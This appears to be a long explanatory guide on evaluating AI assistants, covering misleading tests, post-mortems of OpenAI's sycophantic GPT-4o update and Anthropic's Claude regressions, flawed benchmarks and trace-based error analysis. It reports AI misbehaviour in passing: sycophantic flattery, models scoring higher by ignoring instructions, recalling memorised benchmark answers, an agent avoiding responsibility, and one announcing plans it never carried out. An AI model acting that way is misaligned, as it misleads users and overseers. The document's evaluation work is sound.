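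The illustration also supports putting off measurement in some cases. The team without tests was ahead for 13 weeks, so a company that expects to drop a prototype after six weeks should not spend a fifth of its time testing it.

A further reason to wait is that people may not know what they want until they have seen some outputs. Husain cites research by Shankar and others, who found that grading outputs helps people define their grading criteria. Detailed tests written in the first week could commit the team to a rule it would reject a month later.

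But Anthropic warns that tests become harder to write the longer a team waits, because the team has to work out from a live product what the product was supposed to do. The developers of the shop's assistant could have asked in the first week whether worn boots could be returned. After a year, they would have to reconstruct the rule from thousands of inconsistent answers, some of which customers had relied on.

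Waiting to measure becomes harder to justify once customers depend on the answers or several people are changing the same prompt. It is no longer justified when users say the product has become worse and nobody can check. One engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". By that standard, an assistant that can issue refunds needs tests before it reaches its first customer, while one that suggests names for a pet could go without them for much longer.

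The capability trap makes this moment easy to miss. Repenning and Sterman found that a temporary emphasis on working harder soon became routine, and a team busy with complaints is unlikely to ask whether its prototype is still a prototype. The shop could decide in advance to start testing with, say, the hundredth customer. Until then, its developers could save each odd question they come across, along with the answer they wish the assistant had given.

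## When tests exist and point the wrong way

Suppose the shop does start testing with its hundredth customer. The developers write 50 questions about returns and ask the assistant all of them before every release, using a test copy of the help pages. The copy is missing the old returns page, so the assistant passes 49 of the 50 questions while the live version keeps telling customers that they have 30 days. When the next complaint comes in, the good score gives the developers a reason to doubt it.

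A test can also mislead in the opposite direction, by failing correct answers. If the grader is a line of code that looks for the words "14 days", it will fail an assistant that correctly tells customers they have two weeks. The team may then spend a month trying to fix an assistant that works.

A test can mislead a team by passing a bad product, which gives false reassurance, or by failing a good one, which raises a false alarm. False reassurance is probably harder to notice, because a good score gives nobody a reason to investigate. Some of the most detailed public evidence of false reassurance comes from three post-mortems by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both test their products heavily.

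### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, agree with users too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

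OpenAI had tested the update offline on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls vibe checks, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The offline results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the experienced staff said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

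None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although the company already knew it was a concern. Its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal that the model had become too agreeable. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's training signals, and the A/B test counted the same kind of click. OpenAI acknowledges that this feedback can favour agreeable answers. A user told that their business plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, so the score can rise as the problem gets worse. Testing with more users would not have corrected this bias.

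Testing the changes one at a time did not reveal the problem either. The update combined new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Similarly, the shop's better search made its assistant worse when combined with the old model.

OpenAI and the press disagree about how much the testers knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management went ahead because the A/B test showed users coming back more often. The *Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees,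 according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

If OpenAI's account is right, the testers felt a vague unease that was hard to act on, and a sycophancy test might have made it specific. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI already had the diagnosis and overruled it, and another test would have helped only if someone had the authority to stop the release. On either account, OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than the testers' judgement. Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake.

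The testers' unease is easier to trust in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they disliked every change of tone, their unease was weak evidence. A team can learn how much weight to give its testers' verdicts by recording them and later checking them against what happened.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it might let willing users try some updates early. It also said it would block a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. That commitment may matter more than the new tests, because OpenAI already had evaluations of hallucination and deception but had used them more to track overall progress than to block releases.

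### Faults that disappeared in the average

Bugs in the software that runs Claude on Anthropic's servers made its answers worse in August and September 2025. The company's tests missed the bugs, and privacy rules then made them harder to investigate.

On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8 per cent, began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, where they got worse answers. Suppose Anthropic had run a 500-question test on the live system, and the model normally got 80 per cent right. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, the score would have fallen by only 0.6 points. The standard error of such a score is 1.8 points, so the drop would have been too small to detect.

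On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Many of the answers would still have been right, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a fifth of the misrouted requests had got wrong answers instead of right ones, the score would have dropped by 3.2 points, which is less than two standard errors.

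The misdirected messages were unevenly spread across users, because once the system had sent someone to the wrong server, it tended to send their next messages there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misdirected. One person could get poor responses for an afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing, so users' reports contradicted each other.

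Two further bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could make the software discard the most probable next word. Engineers had found a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault it had been hiding. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

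Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then tried the change on a small group of users. Claude's ability to recover from its own mistakes helps explain why the benchmarks missed the damage. If a coding assistant writes a faulty line, reads the error message and fixes it, a grader that checks only the finished program gives it full marks, even though the user waited longer and saw the mistake. Grading only the outcome can hide a decline in how the assistant works.

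Complaints began in early August and at first looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change because it had seemed routine. Engineers rolled back the bug behind the stray characters on 2 September. They fixed the misdirected requests on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September. They removed the last bug from one older model on 12 September.

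Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations of a model from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. Such tests could have encountered the misdirected requests, which a test on a correctly configured server would never do, however many questions it contained.

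### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, users began complaining about Claude Code again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the decline to three changes. This time the faults were in the harness and its settings, not in the model or the servers.

| Change | When it was live | What testing had shown | Why Anthropic released it |
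|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less intelligence and much less waiting | It judged the trade worthwhile |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing wrong | The bug needed a session left idle for over an hour |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | No loss of quality in several weeks | The set of tests was too narrow |

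Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that medium effort would make Claude Code a little less capable, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* overstates the failure when it concludes that the company's evaluations caught none of the three problems. Anthropic accepted the loss because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users later said they would rather have the more capable setting and choose the quicker one for simple tasks. A test can measure speed and quality, but the team still has to find out which one its customers would rather give up.

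Anthropic could also have misread its usage data. It added notices and a selector so that people could raise the effort, but most left it on medium. People often leave a default alone because they haven't noticed it or don't know what it does, so leaving it on medium didn't necessarily mean they were satisfied.

The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so Claude can see why it made earlier edits. If a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

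The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a fresh session and finishes in ten minutes can't reveal a fault that appears only after an hour's pause. Staff were also running an internal experiment that made the problem harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

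The prompt line set a limit of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for most final replies. Anthropic added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote at length. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

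A single 3 per cent drop is weak evidence. Anthropic does not say how many test cases it used, or how many lines and evaluations the engineers tried. With enough combinations, at least one would show a drop of that size by chance. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared with two models, and removing a sentence carries little risk, so the decision was sensible. But the line was live for only four days, more than a month after complaints began, so it can't explain most of them.

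Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes Claude Code's prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. If a change might reduce intelligence, the company will try it for longer and release it gradually. More employees will use the same version as the public.

The company had promised more sensitive evaluations after the bugs of 2025, yet seven months later its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The promises were mainly about checking that its servers ran the models correctly, which they did in 2026. Tests written after one failure may do little to prevent the next if it starts in another part of the product.

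### What one user's logs could show

The best-known complaint about Claude Code included data. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the person who posted it on GitHub as a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, and InfoQ names her as Stella Laurenzo. The analysis also appears as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which explains that Claude produced the report from benvanik's logs.

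The analysis covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026. Claude Code read 6.6 files for every edit in the first two weeks, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often. These figures measure how Claude worked as well as what it produced, so they could show a deterioration that grading only the finished programs might miss.

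Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied on 6 April in a Hacker News discussion titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He disputed the claim that Anthropic had secretly reduced Claude's reasoning, saying that one of the changes the analysis blamed only hid the reasoning from view. He added that the company had evaluated the medium setting carefully and found it a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic restored the high setting the next day.

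The analysis has serious weaknesses. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change in Anthropic's post-mortem. The workload also changed, as benvanik went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The report's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one, so different kinds of work may account for part of the change.

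A user's script that searched for phrases such as "good stopping point" flagged Claude for trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times in 17 days, and never before 8 March. But the user built the script in response to those incidents, so the earlier zero may mean only that nobody was counting before then.

Other outside measurements disagreed with one another. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code, but a commenter on Hacker News pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code that showed no problem. Both could be right about the tasks they measured. People in the same discussion who gave Claude small, closely specified tasks often said they had noticed no decline, while the AMD complaint concerned long sessions in which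 Claude worked alone for half an hour or more.

According to Nolan, Anthropic's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejects the charge that it was not open with them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) notes that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame. Users were right that the product was worse, though some were wrong about why. Complaints can't be expected to identify the cause reliably, but these were enough to show that the good test results were incomplete.

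### When the test makes a good system look weak

The opposite error can make a team reject a model that would have served it well. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent, then 95 per cent after people corrected the grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

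Anthropic reports the two changes together, but the team that runs the benchmark measured them separately. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* credits the harness with the rise from 42 to 78 per cent and corrected grading with the rise from 78 to 95 per cent. The harness therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

The harness did not help every model.

| Model | With the benchmark's own harness | With Claude Code |
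|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by 9 points with the benchmark's harness but loses by 36 with Claude Code. The leaderboard lists a single run for each score, so the smaller differences could be luck, though a reversal this large is unlikely to be. The benchmark's team suspects that detailed instructions written for weaker models may hold back stronger ones, or that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code.

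Other benchmarks show the same effect. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that a small version of GPT-5.4 solved 38.3 per cent of programming tasks in a basic harness and 50.7 per cent in OpenAI's own harness.

If a team puts a new model into its old harness and the score falls, the score accurately measures that combination, and the team should not release it. But the score alone doesn't show that the new model is worse. To compare the two models fairly, the team would first have to adapt the prompt and tools to the new one.

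The grading errors were simpler. CORE-Bench ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results, to allow for rounding and random variation. When all three results were identical, the range was a single number, so a rounded answer failed. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that expected 96.124991 and rejected 96.12.

Some tasks were also ambiguous, so the grader rejected reasonable interpretations. Another task required the code to download a dataset from an address that no longer worked. Altogether, the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed one task from the benchmark.

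Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20 per cent, because weak agents seldom got far enough to encounter them. As agents improved, faulty tasks made up a growing share of the remaining failures. A product team can expect the same pattern. Most failures in the first month will be real mistakes by the assistant, but once it passes nine cases in ten, a failure is much more likely to be caused by a faulty test.

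Comparing the corrected score of 95 per cent with other models' uncorrected scores would be unfair, because the team describes regrading only the answers Opus 4.5 produced using Claude Code. The errors came to light because Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, examined the results. The benchmark's team confirmed them, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding mistakes that lowered its model's score. Fewer people look for errors that raise a score, so if a team corrects a test only after bad results, the test will gradually become too easy.

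Anthropic also describes how Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem, but the model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built tests for such tasks and saw the improvement more clearly. The original grading may have been accurate, but the tests covered work on which the old and new models differed little. Anthropic sells the model, and its account contains no scores.

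A test can even give models higher scores for ignoring instructions. METR found that several tasks in one of its benchmarks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that ignored the instruction did better than models that stopped at the target, which failed. Anyone choosing a model by those tasks would have favoured those worse at following instructions.

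### Correct repairs marked wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, also rejected correct answers. An AI system is given a description of each problem and changes the code to solve it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works and whether it broke anything else.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

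In 49 problems, the hidden tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that differed in some detail from the original programmer's. One of these tests loads a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so an agent could solve the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One of these came from a code change that had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one of the faults, but the hidden tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed. The remaining seven problems had other defects.

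The 59.4 per cent applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI chose to audit. Across all 500 problems, 16.4 per cent are known to be faulty. If no legitimate solution could pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and a model at 80.9 could gain only 2.7 more points. The test's ceiling could largely explain the apparent slowdown in AI progress.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The benchmark comes from public code, which companies use to train their models. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and gave roughly the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes from memory.

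Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and the total score can't show how much the two effects offset each other. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark in 2024 to remove unfair problems. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and the 500 that passed became the benchmark. If at least a sixth of those were still faulty, a product team whose tests come from one busy developer should expect some bad ones too. The audit also started from problems that models failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions.

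Replacing the benchmark has not ended the problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but the Center for AI Safety had to apply several fixes to its set-up before trying to reproduce OpenAI's results. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that its own benchmark accepts wrong solutions 81 per cent less often than SWE-bench Pro does. Cognition has an interest in the comparison because it makes a coding agent as well as the rival benchmark, but an audit of failures would miss wrongly accepted solutions.

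### Telling a broken test from a weak product

Reading the traces of failed cases is the quickest check. If the shop's assistant wrote that the customer had two weeks to return her boots and the grader rejected it, a developer will see the grader's mistake in seconds. Anthropic advises that failures should seem fair, meaning a reader can tell what the agent got wrong and why. It does not take any score at face value until someone has read some of the traces.

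The team should also confirm that a correct answer can pass. Someone writes the reply they want from the assistant, or carries out the refund by hand, and runs the result through the grader. If that result fails, the test case is broken. Anthropic calls such an answer a reference solution and recommends one for every task.

One reference solution is not enough to show that a test is fair. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified came with the original programmers' own fixes, so each problem had an answer that passed, but the tests still rejected other correct answers. A colleague who hasn't seen the first answer can write a second, and if the grader accepts only one of them, it is probably too narrow. If the two colleagues disagree about what the assistant should have said, the shop has to settle its policy before it can test anything. If the grader is a judge model, the shop also needs to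 check its verdicts against people's.

A test case that fails every time is especially suspect. Anthropic says that if a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. Such models rarely find an ordinary, well-described task impossible, but a wrong file name or a dead web address will make every attempt fail.

The rule works less well for a whole product, because a faulty product can fail as consistently as a faulty test. The shop's live assistant gave the same wrong answer about the boots all ten times, and a test that failed it each time would have been correct. A reference solution helps to show whether the test or the product is at fault. If the correct reply passes the grader but the assistant never produces it, the developers should check whether the assistant has the information and tools it needs, and then look for a fault in the product.

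These checks start from failures, so they mostly uncover false alarms. To look for false reassurance, a team can run the test on something that should fail. According to the CORE-Bench team, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. Submitting a few blank replies would have exposed that. The shop could test a dummy assistant that refuses every return. If it scores well, the test cases include too few customers who are entitled to a return.

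A more demanding check is to break the product on purpose. The developers could put an outdated page back into the test copy of the help pages, or delete half of the prompt, and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the test would not detect the same fault when it happened by accident. Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when its evaluations could not reliably distinguish a working installation of Claude from a broken one.

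Developers can also investigate complaints about wrong answers that, according to the tests, should not occur. They can send the customer's exact message to both the live assistant and the test version. At the shop, the live assistant answers 30 days and the test version answers 14. Their traces match until the retrieval step, where the live assistant finds a page that is missing from the test copy.

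## How reading traces turns complaints into a counted list of failures

After the shop deletes its old returns page, the assistant quotes the right deadline. Customers keep complaining about other answers, and many report that the assistant refused a valid return even though it had their order and the correct policy. The developers conclude that the model is too weak and ask for money to upgrade it.

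They may be right, but they have read only the complaints. Error analysis is a way to find out what usually goes wrong before deciding what to change. Someone who knows the subject reads a sample of traces, writes a note on each one that went wrong, sorts the notes into named failure modes and counts them.

The method comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed in 1967. Researchers using it draw their categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages: the researcher labels whatever seems important in each document (open coding), then links those labels across documents and groups them into categories (axial coding), and finally joins the categories into a theory. The work ends when new documents no longer add anything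 to the categories, a point called saturation.

Product teams keep the labelling, the grouping and the stopping rule, but they count the categories instead of building a theory. They start from the traces because a ready-made list, with entries such as "hallucination" and "toxicity", can omit failures peculiar to one product. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this happening in its author's experiments, where an early list of failure modes omitted the ones that later dominated the traces.

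### Choosing which conversations to read

The shop's developers draw 100 conversations at random from the past month. Only a random sample shows how common each failure is, but it can easily miss rare ones, so they also collect 30 complaints and 20 unusually long conversations.

Each way of picking traces has a weakness, according to Husain and Shankar's guide *AI Evals*. Complaints miss the problems that users don't report. A model that flags likely failures is biased towards the kinds it can already detect. A very long conversation may have nothing wrong with it. The guide therefore recommends including some random traces in every batch.

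The developers should count each batch separately, because mixing in complaints and odd cases would distort the rates. The guide's current procedure includes a shortcut in which an AI agent picks a varied pool of about 100 traces, a person annotates at least 30 of them, and the agent then searches the rest for similar failures. This should turn up more kinds of failure for less reading. The developers should count this pool separately too, because its counts do not estimate how often each kind happens.

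### One note on the first thing that went wrong

An experienced member of the customer service team reads the conversations and marks each one as a pass or a fail. For each fail, she writes a sentence in her own words about what went wrong for the customer. She leaves the reason for later, since diagnosing every case would slow her down. *AI Evals* advises noting even problems that have nothing to do with the model. If the assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, she notes the missing link, even if the developers never gave the assistant a way to fetch one.

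When several things go wrong in one conversation, she notes only the first. Suppose the assistant looks up the wrong order, refuses the return and repeats the refusal when the customer protests. She writes "checked the wrong order", because the other faults followed from that one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar case, in which one planning error led to four visible defects, and counting all four would make one problem look like several.

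The rule hides later faults that would have happened anyway. If the assistant also tends to ignore requests for a human, the count will miss every ignored request that came after another failure. *AgentRx* (2026) avoids this by recording every failure in a run and then marking the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. This method also avoids blaming a slip that the agent corrected by itself, but it takes longer. A team could begin with one note per trace and add independent faults once the person reading the traces knows how the product usually behaves.

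### A hundred conversations at the shop

The notes and numbers in this table are invented.

| Failure mode | A typical note | 100 random conversations | 30 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help page missing, outdated or contradictory | "Quotes the old gift card rules" | 11 | 7 |
| No offer of a person when the customer needed one | "Asks for a human twice, gets the returns policy twice" | 9 | 1 |
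| Wrong order looked up | "She has two orders. It checked the older one" | 6 | 4 |
| Question the customer had already answered | "He gave his order number in the first message" | 3 | 1 |
| Right page and right order, but wrong decision | "Bought 12 days ago, limit is 14, and it refused" | 3 | 14 |
| No failure | | 68 | 3 |

The developers had drawn a fair conclusion from the complaints. In 14 of the 30, the assistant had everything it needed and still made the wrong decision. But this happened in only 3 of the 100 random conversations. A customer who doesn't get a refund she is owed has good reason to complain, while one who can't reach a human may just close the window. If the developers had combined all 130 conversations, wrong decisions would have made up 17 of the 59 failures, one fewer than bad help pages, even though they make up only 3 of the 32 failures in the random sample.

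The team therefore postpones the upgrade. Customer service staff correct the help pages, and the developers make the assistant offer a human agent to anyone who asks for one. A stronger model could not have corrected the help pages, but it might have helped with some of the other failures, such as choosing between two orders. The team can test that by trying one on those conversations.

What to fix first depends on how much harm each failure does as well as how often it occurs. Refusing a valid return does more harm than asking for an order number twice, although the two are equally common in the random sample. The ranking by count is also uncertain. By Wilson's method, 11 failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate from 6 to 19 per cent, and 9 in 100 with a rate from 5 to 16, so another hundred conversations could easily reverse the top two rows.

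The ranking also depends on how finely the reader divides the failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) identifies the same weakness in published failure lists. If she had separated outdated pages (5) from missing ones (4) and contradictory ones (2), the lack of a human would have topped the table. A sensible rule is to group failures that the same repair would fix. The operators of the system described in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) first sorted their failures by the job or file that had failed, but discarded that list because the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated jobs. Once they sorted by mechanism instead, a single defence could protect every job.

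The 20 long conversations contained one failure that is missing from the table. After about thirty messages, the assistant lost track of which item the customer wanted to return. The developers know that this happens, but not how often.

Nurture Boss, a real company, went through the same steps with its assistant for people renting flats. Husain, who worked with the company, reports that its founder's team built a simple page for reading conversations and writing notes beside them. A language model helped group the notes, and the team counted each group in a spreadsheet. Three issues made up more than 60 per cent of all problems: awkward conversations, failures to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant got dates wrong 66 per cent of the time when people wrote things like "two weeks from now". After the team wrote tests for dates, the success rate rose from 33 to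 95 per cent. Husain doesn't report how many conversations lie behind these figures, or how much the assistant improved overall.

Other products have no dominant failure. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) examined 81 cases in which a judge model had given a low score to a system that predicts repairs. In many of them, the system had only worded its answer differently or given more or less detail, so they were not failures. Among the real errors, no type stood out. Reading the cases showed that the low scores overstated the problem, but not which fault to repair first.

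### When to stop reading

The shop's reader finds the last new failure mode in the 58th random conversation, and the remaining 42 only add to the counts of modes already on her list. Those 42 are too few to show that the list is complete. By the same arithmetic as for clean checks, kinds of failure she hasn't seen could still affect about 7 per cent of conversations.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security faults in code that agents had repaired, used a stricter rule. The study stopped when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new label. A hundred traces with nothing new lower the limit to about 3 per cent. *AI Evals* suggests reading at least 100 traces in total and continuing for as long as the reader keeps learning, so the final run with nothing new could be 20 traces or 60. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that nobody has measured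 whether 100 is the best number.

How much a missed failure matters depends on the product. A shop can probably tolerate not knowing about a fault that affects one customer in a hundred, unless the fault is a mistaken refund of £10,000. Developers would do better to search deliberately for rare but serious failures than to read more randomly chosen conversations.

### Standards that change during grading

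The person reading traces will probably change her mind about what counts as a failure. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine people who had built products on language models. The researchers gave them 100 short outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. The participants thought aloud for up to 40 minutes while using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and asks for a thumbs up or down on individual outputs.

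Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included anything other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it", and another admitted to giving bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones.

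Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria as they grade. So a team can't write all its criteria before it starts grading, and it may have to revise its early grades. Suppose the shop's reader passes several conversations in which a customer's request for a human is ignored, and decides only at the fortieth conversation that this is a failure. Unless she regrades the earlier ones, her count of that failure will be too low.

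The study was small, and each participant had only one session, so it can't show whether criteria settle with practice. The researchers suspect that criteria never settle completely, because they depend on outputs that keep changing. The two kinds of drift also deserve different treatment, because adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault improves the test, while relaxing "all" to "most" may improve it or may just lower the standard to one the product can meet.

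*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) found signs of both. The researchers asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for a model's answers, first after reading only the prompt and again after reading three outputs. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet after an output recommended diets she thought unsuitable. But participants also began to write criteria for things the outputs already did, such as using bulleted lists, and the researchers ask whether participants were overfitting, or fitting their standards too closely to the examples.

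The specialists wrote detailed criteria before they saw any output, including limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, so some criteria can come first. *AI Evals* reasonably warns that a detailed marking scheme written in advance can make reviewers overlook problems outside it, but a short list of facts is less likely to do so. The shop can write down the 14-day limit and who pays the postage before anyone reads a conversation, since the outputs should not change either. It can leave open when the assistant should offer to transfer a customer to a person.

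Standards also vary when people judge the same thing twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate an identical research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating hardly changed, and neither did the importance people gave to qualities such as originality, but individual ratings moved a good deal. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's score had to change by 4.4 points to count confidently as a change of opinion. The researchers had also tuned a system for generating ideas to the first set of ratings, and its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the drift. The shop can check for drift by mixing ten old conversations into each new batch. If the reader now fails some that she passed last month, part of any change in the failure rate may come from her.

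### Pass or fail

*AI Evals* and Husain both recommend marking each conversation pass or fail, though many teams would rather score it from one to five. Two people can easily disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and a reader who is unsure can avoid deciding by choosing a middle score. A manager who receives an average of 3.7 still has to ask whether that is good enough, whereas with pass or fail the reader has already decided that for each conversation.

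Zhang, Wang and Chen found that ratings were unstable, which gives this advice some support, but they did not collect pass-or-fail verdicts, which might have been just as unstable. *AI Evals* also argues that scales need larger samples to detect a difference, but this is true only if people use the scales inconsistently. If a careful rater's scores follow a bell curve, splitting them into pass and fail at the midpoint loses information, so detecting a small improvement takes about 57 per cent more cases (π/2 times as many).

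Pass-or-fail labels also hide how bad a failure is. An assistant that used to refuse valid returns rudely and now refuses them politely has improved, but it fails as often as before. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study objected that some criteria "must absolutely pass", while others can fail occasionally.

A team can recover most of the detail lost in a single verdict by splitting a quality into several yes-or-no questions. If a good answer about returns contains five facts, the reader can check each one and see an improvement from two facts to four. The team can record severity in a separate column, marking failures that cost someone money differently from those that merely annoy. But for a first reading, a single verdict and a sentence of explanation are enough, because the sentence records the detail that a score would leave out.

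### What a language model can take over

Sorting notes is tedious, and a language model can propose groups in seconds. Some evidence is encouraging. In a comparison reported in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who did not know who had written each label chose the model's over a human's 58 times out of 95. They described the model's labels as concise and specific.

Lu and colleagues automated the whole method with a program, AutoTraceGT, that reads traces, labels them, groups the labels and stops when new batches add few categories. They tested it on three benchmarks for which human experts had read about 500 runs each and listed the failure modes. The program's categories covered 73 to 91 per cent of the experts' failure modes. It also found some that the experts had missed, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. It did less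 well on individual runs, matching the experts' explanations in 58 to 88 per cent of cases. Another language model judged the matches, so these figures include that model's mistakes.

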